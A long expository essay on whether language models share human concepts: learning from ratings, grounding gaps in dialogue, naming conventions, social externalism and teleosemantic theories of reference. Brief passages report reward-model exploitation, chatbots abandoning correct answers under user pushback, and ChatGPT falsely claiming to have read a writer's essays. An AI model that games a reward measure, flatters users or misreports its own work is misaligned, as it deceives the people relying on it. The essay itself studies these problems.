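Novels, interviews and internet forums are full of people who correct each other and ask what someone meant. A model that learns to predict this text can learn a lot about how people use words, but only as an overhearer. When one forum user tells another "That's not irony", nobody is correcting the model's use of "irony". Training also gives the model no feedback on whether anyone understood it, because the model is scored only on how well it predicts the next word.

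### Learning from ratings

Ratings do respond to what the model itself writes. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps:

1. A model that has already learned from text writes several answers to the same request.
2. A person ranks the answers.
3. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict such rankings. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$.
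4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose a user asks whether a colleague's email, "Send me the file by noon", was rude. One answer is that it was, because it lacks a "please". Another is that it was brisk but normal between close colleagues, and the rater prefers this one. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 and the other −1, it assigns a probability of 0.88 to the rater's choice.

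The model could learn from many such choices to apply "rude" more narrowly, much as a child might from a parent's corrections. But a ranking doesn't include the rater's reason. The rater may have liked the second answer because it was reassuring, and a model that learned only to reassure people would earn the same reward. Researchers could test which of these the model had learned by asking it about a plainly insulting email that the user had written. They could also ask it which character in a story will take offence, a question that reassurance wouldn't help it answer.

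Rane and colleagues worry that RLHF changes behaviour without anyone knowing exactly how those changes affect a system's understanding of concepts. They describe the evidence fairly, but parents also respond only to what a child says and does. Correcting behaviour can change a concept if the learner generalises in the right way. RLHF might do this too, because it usually adjusts the same parameters that the model uses for everything else. Studdiford and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models judge similarity more as people do, but this is only weak evidence that RLHF changes concepts, since instruction tuning often includes imitating example answers as well as learning from ratings.

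Beuls and Van Eecke also warn that a program can exploit almost any measure it is rewarded for. How often a shop's door opens is a good sign of how busy the shop is, until the owner pays staff for each opening and they start opening the door themselves. Similarly, a high score from the reward model may be good evidence that an answer uses "rude" well, until training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highly, whether or not it uses the word well.

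### Checking what someone means

People in conversation can ask what a word means before a misunderstanding does harm. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, tested how often models do this. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English teaching and requests for charitable donations. They gave GPT-3.5 each conversation up to a point where the supporter, teacher or fundraiser was about to speak, and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and GPT-3.5 messages for three acts that help people establish common ground.

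| Setting | Follow-up question (people; GPT-3.5) | Acknowledgement (people; GPT-3.5) | Clarifying question (people; GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9%; 10.8% | 12.9%; 1.1% | 3.1%; 0% |
| Teaching | 12.0%; 11.6% | 16.6%; 5.7% | 3.8%; 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2%; 1.7% | 6.1%; 1.8% | 0.3%; 0% |

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain such an act. Some of this difference arises because the researchers counted a message as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else. A reply that began "I can understand why that would make you feel down" and went on to give advice did not count. The lack of clarifying questions is harder to explain this way, although people seldom asked them either.

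When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, the share of its emotional support messages that contained follow-up questions rose to 42%, well above the human rate. Its timing improved less. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the real supporters about when to ask a follow-up question rose from 0.12 to 0.26. Two people agreed at only 0.36, so there is often no single right moment. For clarifying questions, people agreed at 0.48, but the model did no better than chance.

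Shaikh and colleagues found evidence that training on preferences contributes to the problem. Raters usually judge one answer at a time, and an answer that completes the task may look better than one that asks a question. In one synthetic preference dataset, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. As the researchers trained an open model on this dataset, it matched people less and less in when it used each of the three acts. Such acts also became rarer in other models, which were trained on real people's preferences. Training on ratings, a form of social feedback, may make a model worse at the exchanges through which people agree on meanings. These results come from older models, so they are weak evidence about how often current chatbots ask what someone means.

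### Shorter names for the same thing

People who talk repeatedly about the same thing tend to settle on a short name for it, as Brennan and Clark's card players did. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested whether five vision-language models do the same.

In their game, a speaker describes one of four similar pictures and a listener picks it out. Each picture comes up six times. The researchers took the pictures and messages from 54 recorded games between people. When a model was the speaker, GPT-4 acted as the listener.

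None of the models shortened their descriptions without prompting. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer ones as the game went on, while two open models mostly repeated themselves. When the researchers told the models to be briefer, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude shortened their descriptions but kept changing the wording, so the listener had to interpret a new description each time. They behaved much as people do only when the instructions also told them to reuse words from earlier messages.

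Training on human conversations had evidently not been enough to teach the models this habit. The researchers also altered the 54 human transcripts so that the speaker kept repeating the first description of each picture. In every case, the two open models gave the altered transcript a higher probability than the real one.

Models were better at understanding a partner's short names. When the pictures appeared only once, at the start, GPT-4 and Claude reached 100% accuracy by the end of the game, about the same as people. But each picture kept its label throughout, so a model could learn to match phrases to labels without looking at the pictures. When the researchers reshuffled the pictures before every turn, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 91.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

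*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a harder game with a board of 20 abstract shapes. It compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with recordings of 42 human pairs. The GPT-5 pairs found the right shape in 95.0% of rounds, and the human pairs did so in 99.8%. But the GPT-5 pairs used about 129 words per round, compared with about 21 for the human pairs, and GPT-5's descriptions did not get shorter.

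The two GPT-5 agents in a pair used very similar words for the same shape, probably because they were copies of one model and not because they had reached an agreement. The researchers matched rounds from different pairs that described the same shape at a similar stage of the game. Among people, wording overlapped much less between speakers who had not played together than between partners. Among GPT-5 agents, the overlap was about the same in both cases.

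The gap that Hua and Artzi found therefore seems to remain in GPT-5, but this test has weaknesses. The researchers stopped a session if the speaker revealed the target's label, and the average GPT-5 session lasted only 20 rounds, compared with 78 for people. With 20 shapes on the board, GPT-5 had few chances to describe the same shape twice, whereas people described each about four times. The researchers also chose the GPT-5 settings that gave the most correct answers, which may have favoured long descriptions. Two copies of the model that already use the same words also have little need to agree on them. Pairing a person with a model would be a better test, and Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues in which models failed to establish common ground with human and AI partners.

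GPT-5 may also rarely check its understanding. Its pairs needed an average of 2.03 messages to find the right shape, barely more than one description and one reply, so the guesser can rarely have asked a question. However, such long descriptions may have left little to ask about.

Hua and Artzi suggest that models fail to shorten their messages because long ones take them no effort. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), which trained a speaker model and a listener model on simulated games of this kind, supports this. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the models formed such conventions only when training rewarded both success and short messages. If so, models can learn to shorten their messages without a body or human partners, but ordinary training doesn't reward them for it.

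### Conventions in groups of models

Models can also settle on a common name as a group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment in which 24 copies of a model met in random pairs and each chose one of ten letters as a "name". Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed a copy's last five games but did not mention that the copy belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by about the 15th round.

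This resembles how Guilbeault and colleagues' large human groups came to share labels, but it requires much less. Guilbeault's players had to decide which shapes a label covered, whereas these letters named nothing. In a version with two letters, agents from one model nearly always kept their letter after a first match (99.4%) and switched after a first mismatch (97.3%). A simple mathematical model of the game produced much the same rise in agreement. The experiment is good evidence that models can coordinate on a word, but not that they can form a shared concept.

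The groups also showed biases that tests of single agents would miss. Agents had no clear initial preference between Q and M, yet their groups usually settled on M because the agents responded unevenly to experience. After two mismatches, an agent from one model that had just played Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had just played M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated over many games, differences like this can decide which name a group of models adopts.

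### Agents that learn words by using them

Beuls and Van Eecke think machines should learn language as children do, by communicating about things they perceive. Text shows a model which words people used, but often not why. If a colleague mentions that the laboratory door was locked this morning, you can infer that it usually isn't, because otherwise the colleague would have little reason to mention it. That inference requires thinking about what the speaker is trying to do.

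In one experiment, ten simulated agents began without any words. In each exchange, two agents observed a scene of three to ten geometrical objects, each represented by 20 measurements such as area and colour. The speaker used or invented a word for one object, and the listener pointed to the object that fitted the word best. The speaker then pointed to the object it had named.

For each measurement $i$, an agent's concept has a typical value $\mu_i$, a spread $\sigma_i$ and a weight $\omega_i$ for how much that measurement matters. The fit between a concept $c$ and an object with measurements $x_i$ is

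$$\text{sim}(c,x)=\sum_i \frac{\omega_i}{\sum_j \omega_j}\,e^{-|x_i-\mu_i|/\sigma_i}$$

If only two measurements matter equally and the rest don't matter, an object that is typical in one and a full spread away from typical in the other scores (1 + 0.37)/2, or about 0.68. After a successful exchange, both agents move the concept's typical values towards the object's and become more likely to use the word again. After a failure, they become less likely to use it.

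After a million exchanges, the agents succeeded 99.65% of the time on new scenes, each using about 47 words. One agent's word "demoxu" depended on three measurements of size, and the agent used it mostly for small spheres. When agents received chemical analyses of wine, one learned "zapose" for wines with about 12 grams of sugar per litre. These words have a simple kind of sensorimotor and social grounding, because measurements and a partner's responses shape what they mean. But the agents learned to share concepts with each other, not with people, so interaction with other machines is not enough for human-like concepts, even when those machines perceive the same scene.

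In a second experiment, a learner had to answer a tutor's questions in English. Suppose the tutor asks "How many blocks are there?" and then gives the answer, four. The learner looks for a series of operations that produces four, such as picking out the cubes and counting them. If it later hears "How many spheres are there?", it can compare the two questions and learn the pattern "How many Xs are there?" It answered nearly all the questions correctly after about 25,000 exchanges. However, it started with concepts of shape and colour and with the ability to count, which takes children years to learn.

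These agents mastered only a few dozen words or one family of questions in very tidy worlds, while large language models can discuss almost anything. Beuls and Van Eecke concede that their approach is not yet a practical alternative and don't claim that it will match large models soon. The agents in the first experiment didn't learn especially quickly either, taking about 50,000 exchanges, or 10,000 per agent, to reach 90% success. Training a large model through real conversations would take far more conversations than people could provide, so engineers would need simulated partners or a reward model, which the language model might learn to exploit.

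### What lasts after a conversation

Joint attention has the weakest counterpart in language models. A user who uploads a photograph and asks about the object in the corner directs the model to that object, but only after training has shaped the model's concepts. Correction has a closer counterpart in RLHF, although a ranking gives the model less information than a child gets from a parent who explains why a remark was rude.

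Lasting change is harder to compare, because people learn from one conversation at several levels. A child who hears at dinner that a remark was rude may remember that her grandmother dislikes such remarks, and may also use "rude" differently with everyone from then on. Beuls and Van Eecke's agents also keep what they learn from each exchange. But in the reference games and the naming game, the language models' parameters stayed the same, so anything the models learned from earlier rounds depended on a record of those rounds.

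If you tell a chatbot that you use "rude" only for deliberate insults, it can follow your usage for the rest of the conversation. Some chatbots also save notes and add them to later prompts, which is similar to remembering how a particular friend talks. A company may also train a new version on conversations or ratings, which can change how the model uses the word with everyone. But that training combines feedback from many people, so your correction may have no noticeable effect.

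Current chatbots can adapt to one person and can learn from a whole community, but one person's correction does not normally lead to both. This is partly a design choice. Hua and Artzi cite a smaller system, built by Hawkins and colleagues in 2020, that kept updating its parameters as it played reference games with a partner. Doing the same with a large model would be expensive, and a company would also have to decide whose use of "rude" the model should learn.

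## Whether using our words is enough to share their reference

When someone corrects your use of a word, you usually learn something about a thing you were already talking about. In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge described a patient who has had arthritis for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis affects only the joints. The patient accepts this and asks what else could be wrong with his leg. He doesn't insist that he was using "arthritis" for some other condition, so he seems to have had a false belief about arthritis.

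Burge then imagined the same man in a community whose doctors also use "arthritis" for certain pains outside the joints. His body, his experiences and everything he says to himself are exactly as before, but now he is right that he has arthritis in his thigh. So what his concept refers to must depend partly on how other people use the word, a view called social externalism.

Hilary Putnam had made a similar point in 1975. Many people who know the words "elm" and "beech" cannot tell the trees apart. Yet if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) explain in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that the word still refers to beeches when that person uses it. This is partly because the community has always used it for beeches, and partly because ordinary speakers use it for whatever tree the experts call a beech.

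A person with a very limited conception of something can therefore have the ordinary concept of it. If so, a machine's ignorance of how apples taste might be just a gap in its conception of apples, like the gaps in most people's conceptions of elms.

### A chatbot that has never seen a rash

Patrick Butlin applied this idea to machines in 2021. His example is a medical chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms, infers a likely diagnosis and recommends what to do. Butlin argues that although the chatbot receives only text, it could have the concepts RASH, SKIN and RED, with the same reference as ours.

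Butlin argues that to reach a diagnosis, the chatbot would almost certainly build up a record of the patient's condition, for example that there is a red patch on one calf and that the patient lives in the tropics. Its advice would tend to be good if the record was accurate and bad if it wasn't. He takes this as a reason to think that the record is about the patient's leg, and not only about the words the patient typed. Mandelkern and Linzen note that he did not extend the argument to plain language models, which he thought had only linguistic functions.

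A state could be about a leg without involving any concepts, as may be true of much animal perception. Butlin therefore adds a condition from the philosopher Gareth Evans, the Generality Constraint. Anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. If the chatbot can represent that the rash is red and the ankle is swollen, it must also be able to represent that the ankle is red and the rash is swollen. A neural network can store its concepts in any form and still meet this condition, as long as it can represent these combinations.

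Elisabeth Camp pointed out that a creature can meet this condition in a fairly trivial way. An animal might represent a fruit as blue only when a blue fruit is in front of it, and might be unable to use the information even when that would be worthwhile. A more substantial ability would let it combine ideas without a prompt from the senses. Butlin expects a good medical chatbot to need this ability. When a patient mentions a rash, the chatbot has to consider shingles, which the patient hasn't mentioned, and choose questions to test that idea.

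Researchers can test for this ability, but fluent conversation alone does not show that a system has it. CLIP had learned a good deal about horses, grass and eating, but it often failed to distinguish a horse eating grass from grass eating a horse. Similarly, a chatbot might handle "swollen ankle" well because the phrase is common, but confuse which symptom affects which body part when a patient has a swollen earlobe and an itchy ankle.

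### Borrowing a word's reference

Butlin then explains how the chatbot's concept RASH would come to refer to rashes. Philosophers have offered three accounts of how people's concepts get their reference from other people's words, and he argues that all three would apply to chatbots too.

Putnam and Burge appealed to deference. By Butlin's criterion, you defer if you are disposed to change how you apply a concept and its associated word when you learn that experts apply it differently. Suppose the chatbot has the information that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and it calls a patient's marker-pen drawing a tattoo. If the patient corrects it and the chatbot then stops treating such drawings as tattoos, it has deferred.

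Current chatbots can defer to others within a conversation, but they often defer to the wrong people. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) cites research in which chatbots frequently abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. If a chatbot agrees with any patient who insists that arthritis can affect the thigh, its use of "arthritis" depends on who spoke last. A chatbot that accepted a correction from a rheumatology textbook but resisted the mistaken patient would have a much better claim to share our concept. Experimenters could test for this by giving the same chatbot good and bad corrections.

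People may also come to defer to chatbots. *Technohybridism* (2026) asks how a community's meanings might change once models' output becomes part of its conversation. If patients defer to a chatbot about what counts as a rash, while the chatbot follows the way patients talk, neither the patients nor the chatbot is deferring to anyone who has examined the skin.

Laura and François Schroeter offer an account that does not depend on experts. When you read two sentences about Venice, you combine what they tell you without asking whether they concern the same city. We treat other people's uses of a word the same way, and the Schroeters think this binds everyone's concepts into a "representational tradition" with a single reference. A medical chatbot would combine what patients say about "shingles" with what it already had under that word, unless the conversation was clearly about roofing.

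Language models combine information in this way on an enormous scale. However, the Schroeters describe how things seem to a thinker, and it is unclear whether anything seems any way to a chatbot. Butlin can reply that people rarely notice themselves combining information either. But if combining information is enough, a hospital database that files its records under "shingles" also counts as part of the tradition. The requirement that concepts recombine would have to exclude it.

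On the remaining account, from Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan, a concept refers to what the thinker uses it to track. We often track things by listening to others. If I can't recognise a curlew's call but you tell me whenever you hear one, my concept CURLEW still responds to curlews. Fodor compared this with relying on a scientific instrument. Similarly, a chatbot could have an internal symbol that becomes active when patients report headaches. The symbol would sometimes become active by mistake, but people also make mistakes about curlews.

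But the symbol would correlate even more closely with *reports* of headaches than with headaches, since someone who invents a headache to get off work would activate it just as well. Butlin can answer that the chatbot's job is to help people with headaches, so the symbol's function is to track headaches. This is sensible, but it makes the argument depend on the claim about the chatbot's function as well as on its use of our words.

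Two people can also misunderstand each other even when their concepts refer to the same thing. In an example from Brian Loar, two commuters watch a man on television without realising that he is the man they see on the train each morning. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and the other thinks the remark is about the man on the train. Butlin doubts that this would be a special problem for chatbots, because we assume that others mean the same thing as we do by most ordinary words.

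### What a word's history can do

Mandelkern and Linzen set a lower standard than Butlin, because they ask whether a model's words refer, not whether the model has concepts. If ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, their trail is not about anybody. Now suppose you get a text with the same words from Luke, a student who knows only what he read about Peano in one inaccurate sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so that belief can't connect the name to Peano. The connection must come from the people Luke got the name from, whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

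A language model trained on that sentence got the name from the same people. Sceptics object that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that strings alone don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings a model receives have histories, which can fix their reference even for a reader who doesn't know those histories. They think the important question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, which they leave open.

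They end with a man called Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen of text, yet he learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably say that Izzy has joined our linguistic community and can refer to Peano. The example is a good reason to doubt that reference requires perception of the outside world, but a weaker reason to think that models refer, because we naturally assume that Izzy really wants to get out.

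Grindrod argued in 2024 that a model's words can have content even if the model has no mental states. He borrows Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers can recognise the person or thing named and add new information about it, while consumers use the information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod thinks language models are consumers of all their words.

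Grindrod reaches the same result from Millikan's theory of language. On that theory, people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and a particular use of the word has meaning if this usefulness helps to explain why that use occurred. The usefulness of words doesn't help to explain the ants' trail, but Grindrod thinks it does help to explain a language model's output, because training picks up the patterns it has left in text. He denies that the same is true of a crude program that chooses each word from the previous one alone. But the difference seems to be one of degree, since even the crude program writes "apple" after "ripe" because people have found those words useful for talking about ripe apples.

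Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. They think philosophers have built human peculiarities into their theories of reference and should remove them before applying the theories to machines. They propose that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. If most of what a model has stored under "Peano" ultimately comes from Peano, the name refers to him, even if much of the information is false.

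In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) object that if a name refers to the main source of the information a model has stored under it, the model will often refer to the wrong person. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the main source for that name is a famous boxer, a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. They add that most effects do not represent their causes, so having a dominant cause is not enough to make something a representation.

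Philosophers who think that models' words have meaning also disagree about how the words get it. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, relies on Saul Kripke's theory that a name refers to the person who first received it because a chain of speakers links later uses back to that person. He extends the theory to words for kinds of things. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, finds this strategy needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's names don't belong to human chains of communication at all, but that its output can still be true or false.

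### The objection from intentions

For Kripke, a name keeps its reference as it passes along a chain of speakers only if each person who receives it intends to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer using it to refer to the emperor.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base a general objection on intentions of this kind. They imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so her listeners assume she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention helps to determine which kind of bat her word refers to, even though her audience has good reason to interpret her differently.

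They argue that the same is true of pronouns, of words like "tall", and ultimately of every word. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so something about the speaker must determine which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English.

The intention need not be conscious. Sita has an implicit intention to talk about the animal if she says "bat" because of her concept of the animal, which she can combine with her other concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a language model has nothing equivalent. It works on numbered fragments of text, many of which are not meaningful units, and training teaches it only to predict more fragments. They say its vector for "bat" is the same whichever kind of bat is in question. They conclude that readers supply the meaning by pretending that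 a competent speaker wrote the output. We can still learn from this pretence. When we ask a chatbot which mammals can fly and it replies with a sentence containing "bats", we take the word to mean the animals because that makes the sentence relevant.

The claim about the vector for "bat" is true only of a model's first step. After that, as Stone and Stojnić point out, the numbers depend on context, so "bat" is represented differently in passages about caves and about cricket, which affects what the model writes next. The same process could help to separate one Muhammad from another. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, an internal state would look rather like an implicit intention if it was specific to the animal, combined freely with other states and led the model to write "bat". Whether the state was about bats would be a further question, but we can't answer it just by describing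 the model's arithmetic, since a description of Sita's neurons one at a time wouldn't mention bats either.

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack the communicative intentions philosophers describe, but they deny that words need such intentions to have meaning. In one example, a doctor means to remind his child about a test but sends the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse by mistake, and the nurse gives a patient a test at four. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although the doctor didn't intend to give any. People also sometimes say "bat" when they intend to say "racket". The word is still "bat" because their language system selected it, and its meaning comes from the history through which they acquired it.

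These cases show that words can mean something the speaker didn't intend. But the doctor and the person who says "bat" are ordinary people with many intentions, so the cases don't show that words could have meaning if their producer had never intended anything. To show that, Stone and Stojnić need their theory about the history of words.

They have a stronger argument based on how people criticise chatbots. In 2025 ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read every word of her essays, although it had not retrieved them. They argue that we can call this false only if we accept that the sentence has a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that it is false on its most natural interpretation, and it is hard to see what practical difference that makes.

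Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but produces meaningful copies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopier preserves the meaning of what someone wrote, whereas a model composes new text. They imagine a community that writes exactly the same sentences as we do but means very different things by them. A model trained on that community's sentences would end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours, so they conclude that a model isn't sensitive to what makes its output intelligible.

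This is a fair objection to the claim about sensitivity, but it does not show that the model's words fail to refer. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there had the same beliefs about their liquid as we had about ours, yet their word "water" referred to a different substance. Externalists accept that two speakers can be internally alike while their words refer to different things, so they can accept the same of two models.

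Much of this dispute concerns what it takes for a *sentence* to have meaning, and a model's sentences could have meaning even if the model shared none of our concepts. A photocopied field guide refers to birds, but the photocopier does not have the concept BIRD. Social externalism helps explain which concept a thinker has, provided the thinker has some concept to go with the word, but it does not explain what makes something a thinker. Whether a machine has concepts that refer to what ours do therefore depends mostly on the conditions Butlin adds, which are that the system has states about the world and can recombine them. A chatbot that meets these conditions could have a concept that refers to rashes without ever having seen one. Otherwise, its words may still refer to rashes, but it has no concept that does.

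### RED, PAIN and Mary

Some concepts may be impossible to borrow from other people. A phenomenal concept is one that a thinker can have only after a certain kind of conscious experience. The usual example comes from Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn something new. Jackson used this to argue that some facts are not physical. Some philosophers reply that Mary learns no new fact but gains a phenomenal concept of something she could already think about in scientific terms.

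Derek Ball argued in 2009 that there are no phenomenal concepts, meaning concepts that a person can have only by having the relevant experience. Mary has read and understood a great deal about red while still in her room, though she has never seen it. If Burge's patient can share the concept ARTHRITIS despite his mistake, Mary can share the concept that English speakers express by "red". So having that concept does not require seeing red.

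A defender of phenomenal concepts can reply that "red" is associated with two concepts, and that words can pass on only the one that does not require experience. Butlin thinks this has awkward consequences. Suppose Mary, still in her room, thinks that seeing red is a phenomenal state, and a sighted person expresses a thought in the same words. The defender must say that the two are thinking different thoughts, that the sighted person has two concepts for one word, or that the sighted person also lacks the phenomenal concept. But having two concepts of one thing is not so strange. Loar's commuters had two concepts of the stockbroker, and a sighted person might think of a tomato's colour both as the colour called "red" and as *that* look.

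Who is right matters little for reference. Both concepts would refer to the same colour, so Mary can think about red before she sees it, as people born blind evidently can. A chatbot could too, if it had concepts at all. It might lack one way of thinking about red, but Butlin argues that it could still understand a sentence such as "rashes are typically red". He makes the same point about action with the athlete Zion Clark, who was born without legs but can certainly understand a sentence about someone kicking a ball.

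PAIN is a harder case than RED because pain is itself an experience, whereas red is a property of tomatoes that Mary could detect with an instrument. Kripke argued that we pick out pain by how it feels. But social externalism may require only that *some* members of the community do. In Evans's terms, people who get headaches are the producers of the word "headache", and anyone who has never had one can still be a consumer. The few people born unable to feel pain learn the word from others, and when a doctor warns them that an injury would normally hurt, it seems wrong to say that they can't think about what the doctor means. A medical chatbot would be almost the reverse of Burge's patient, who has felt arthritis but is wrong about the medical facts.

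However, these human cases are less extreme than the chatbot's. People who cannot feel pain still know hunger and other discomforts, and Mary has seen black, white and grey. A system without any experience would have no sensation of its own to compare with pain. Some philosophers who accept social externalism think that borrowing reference fails when a thinker's understanding is too poor or too different from other people's, but there is no agreed minimum. Even if a chatbot's PAIN does refer to pain, the chatbot will depend on people to identify new cases, whereas someone with a strange new ache can usually tell that it is a pain by feeling it.

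## Whether training can make a model's states be about the world

A chatbot can borrow the reference of "headache" from other people only if it has a concept to go with the word, so some of its internal states must already be about something. Researchers can often find a state in a model that responds to one kind of thing and little else. But a state can't simply be about whatever it responds to, because then it could never be wrong.

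### Information without error

Suppose an image model has an internal state that becomes active for 95 pictures of dogs, 5 pictures of foxes at dusk, and nothing else. If one picture in ten shows a dog, the activity raises the probability of a dog from 10% to 95%, so the state carries information about dogs, as smoke does about fire. It is an even more reliable sign of a dog or a fox at dusk, because every picture that activated it showed one or the other. If a state is about whatever it signals most reliably, this one is about dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk and was right all 100 times. We would like to say instead that it represents dogs and was wrong five times.

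We can explain away any other mistake in the same way, by adding its cause to the list of things the state is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Teleosemantics tries to solve this problem with the idea of function. It is a family of theories on which a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected the state to do. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but only the pumping kept earlier animals alive, so pumping explains why hearts exist and is their function. A heart that stops still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state could have the function of carrying information about dogs and fail to perform it when a fox activates the state.

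Fred Dretske argued in 1988 that an individual's learning can supply such functions. For example, a young bird might have a state that happens to become active when it sees a certain orange butterfly. After a few bitter mouthfuls, the state comes to control whether the bird eats because it indicates bitter butterflies. If a harmless lookalike later activates the state, it misrepresents the lookalike as bitter.

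Ruth Millikan holds that what a signal is about depends on how the rest of the animal uses it. When something small and dark crosses a frog's view, cells in its eye respond and its tongue strikes. These strikes fed earlier frogs only when there was food to catch, so on her theory the signal is about food, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander thought the signal is about small, dark, moving things, in which case the frog was right about the pellet but unlucky that it wasn't food. The evolutionary history of frogs does not obviously favour either reading. It is similarly unclear whether a model's state is about dogs or about dog-like patterns in pictures, though Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers have worried too much about this kind of indeterminacy.

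Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) argues that a system's functions can come from learning by feedback as well as from natural selection, and that its states have the contents that best explain how the system succeeds. Since training is a form of learning by feedback, a trained network is at least the kind of thing that can have content on this view.

### How tuning could give a state its function

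Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's Octopus Test (2020) illustrates why many people doubt that training on text alone could make a model's states be about the world. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The octopus has never come across a coconut, and its messages seem to have only the meaning the castaways read into them.

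Coelho Mollo and Millière argue against this intuition in their paper on the vector grounding problem, which appeared in its final form in February 2026. They hold that a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, however indirect the causal link, and if evolution, learning or training selected it because it carries that information.

Text can supply the causal route, because people who have dealt with fires write about fires. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) treats the traces of human reference in language as the only likely source of reference in language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare such a model to someone who has heard about enriched uranium but has never been near it. That person's thoughts are about uranium, regardless of how anyone else interprets them. In their 2026 summary, they concede that models, unlike people, depend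 *completely* on such second-hand routes.

They argue that the clearest source of selection is tuning on people's ratings of answers, if those ratings depend at least partly on accuracy. For example, people sometimes write as if Sydney were the capital of Australia, and a model trained only to continue text may do the same. Suppose raters reward "Canberra" and penalise "Sydney". Tuning then strengthens whichever states help to produce the right answer. These states help because they carry information about which city is the capital, and so they acquire the function of carrying that information. If they later lead the model to write "Sydney", they misrepresent Australia. A model can make many such errors and still have states that are about the world.

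Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that tuning, a marginal procedure, could decide whether a model's states are about anything, since models are impressive before they are tuned. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a model is has no bearing on whether its states are about anything. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding anything about them. A reader of their summary worried instead that the view is too permissive, since any simple controller tuned by an engineer would also qualify. Coelho Mollo and Millière could probably accept this, because they don't think such basic content implies a mind.

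A more serious difficulty is that raters reward what they believe. If they think Napoleon was unusually short, tuning will strengthen states that lead to that answer. The raters' approval fits the record of rewards perfectly, whereas truth fits it only fairly well, so the problem of the foxes seems to return. But in teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on why it survived, not just on what best fits the record. Truth is part of the reason if raters looked up the answers, but not if they rewarded whatever sounded confident. The argument is therefore strongest for facts that raters checked, and Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves limit it to subjects on which tuning emphasised accuracy.

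### Is predicting words only about words?

Butlin concluded in 2021 that GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word, could represent the words "skin", "red" and "rash", but not skin, redness or rashes themselves. He reasoned that it needed to keep track only of language to continue text in a likely way. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test correctly, but on Butlin's account it could name the king before John just by representing that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He preferred this explanation partly because he expected GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions too.

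People can use GPT-3 to answer questions, but Butlin doesn't think this changes what its states are about. He holds that only a thing's "proper" function, the performance that guided how it was made or modified, can fix content. A brick can serve as a doorstop, but that isn't its proper function because nobody shaped it for that purpose. A chatbot built to diagnose rashes would have a proper function that concerns skin, so Butlin disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière less about tuned chatbots than about plain language models.

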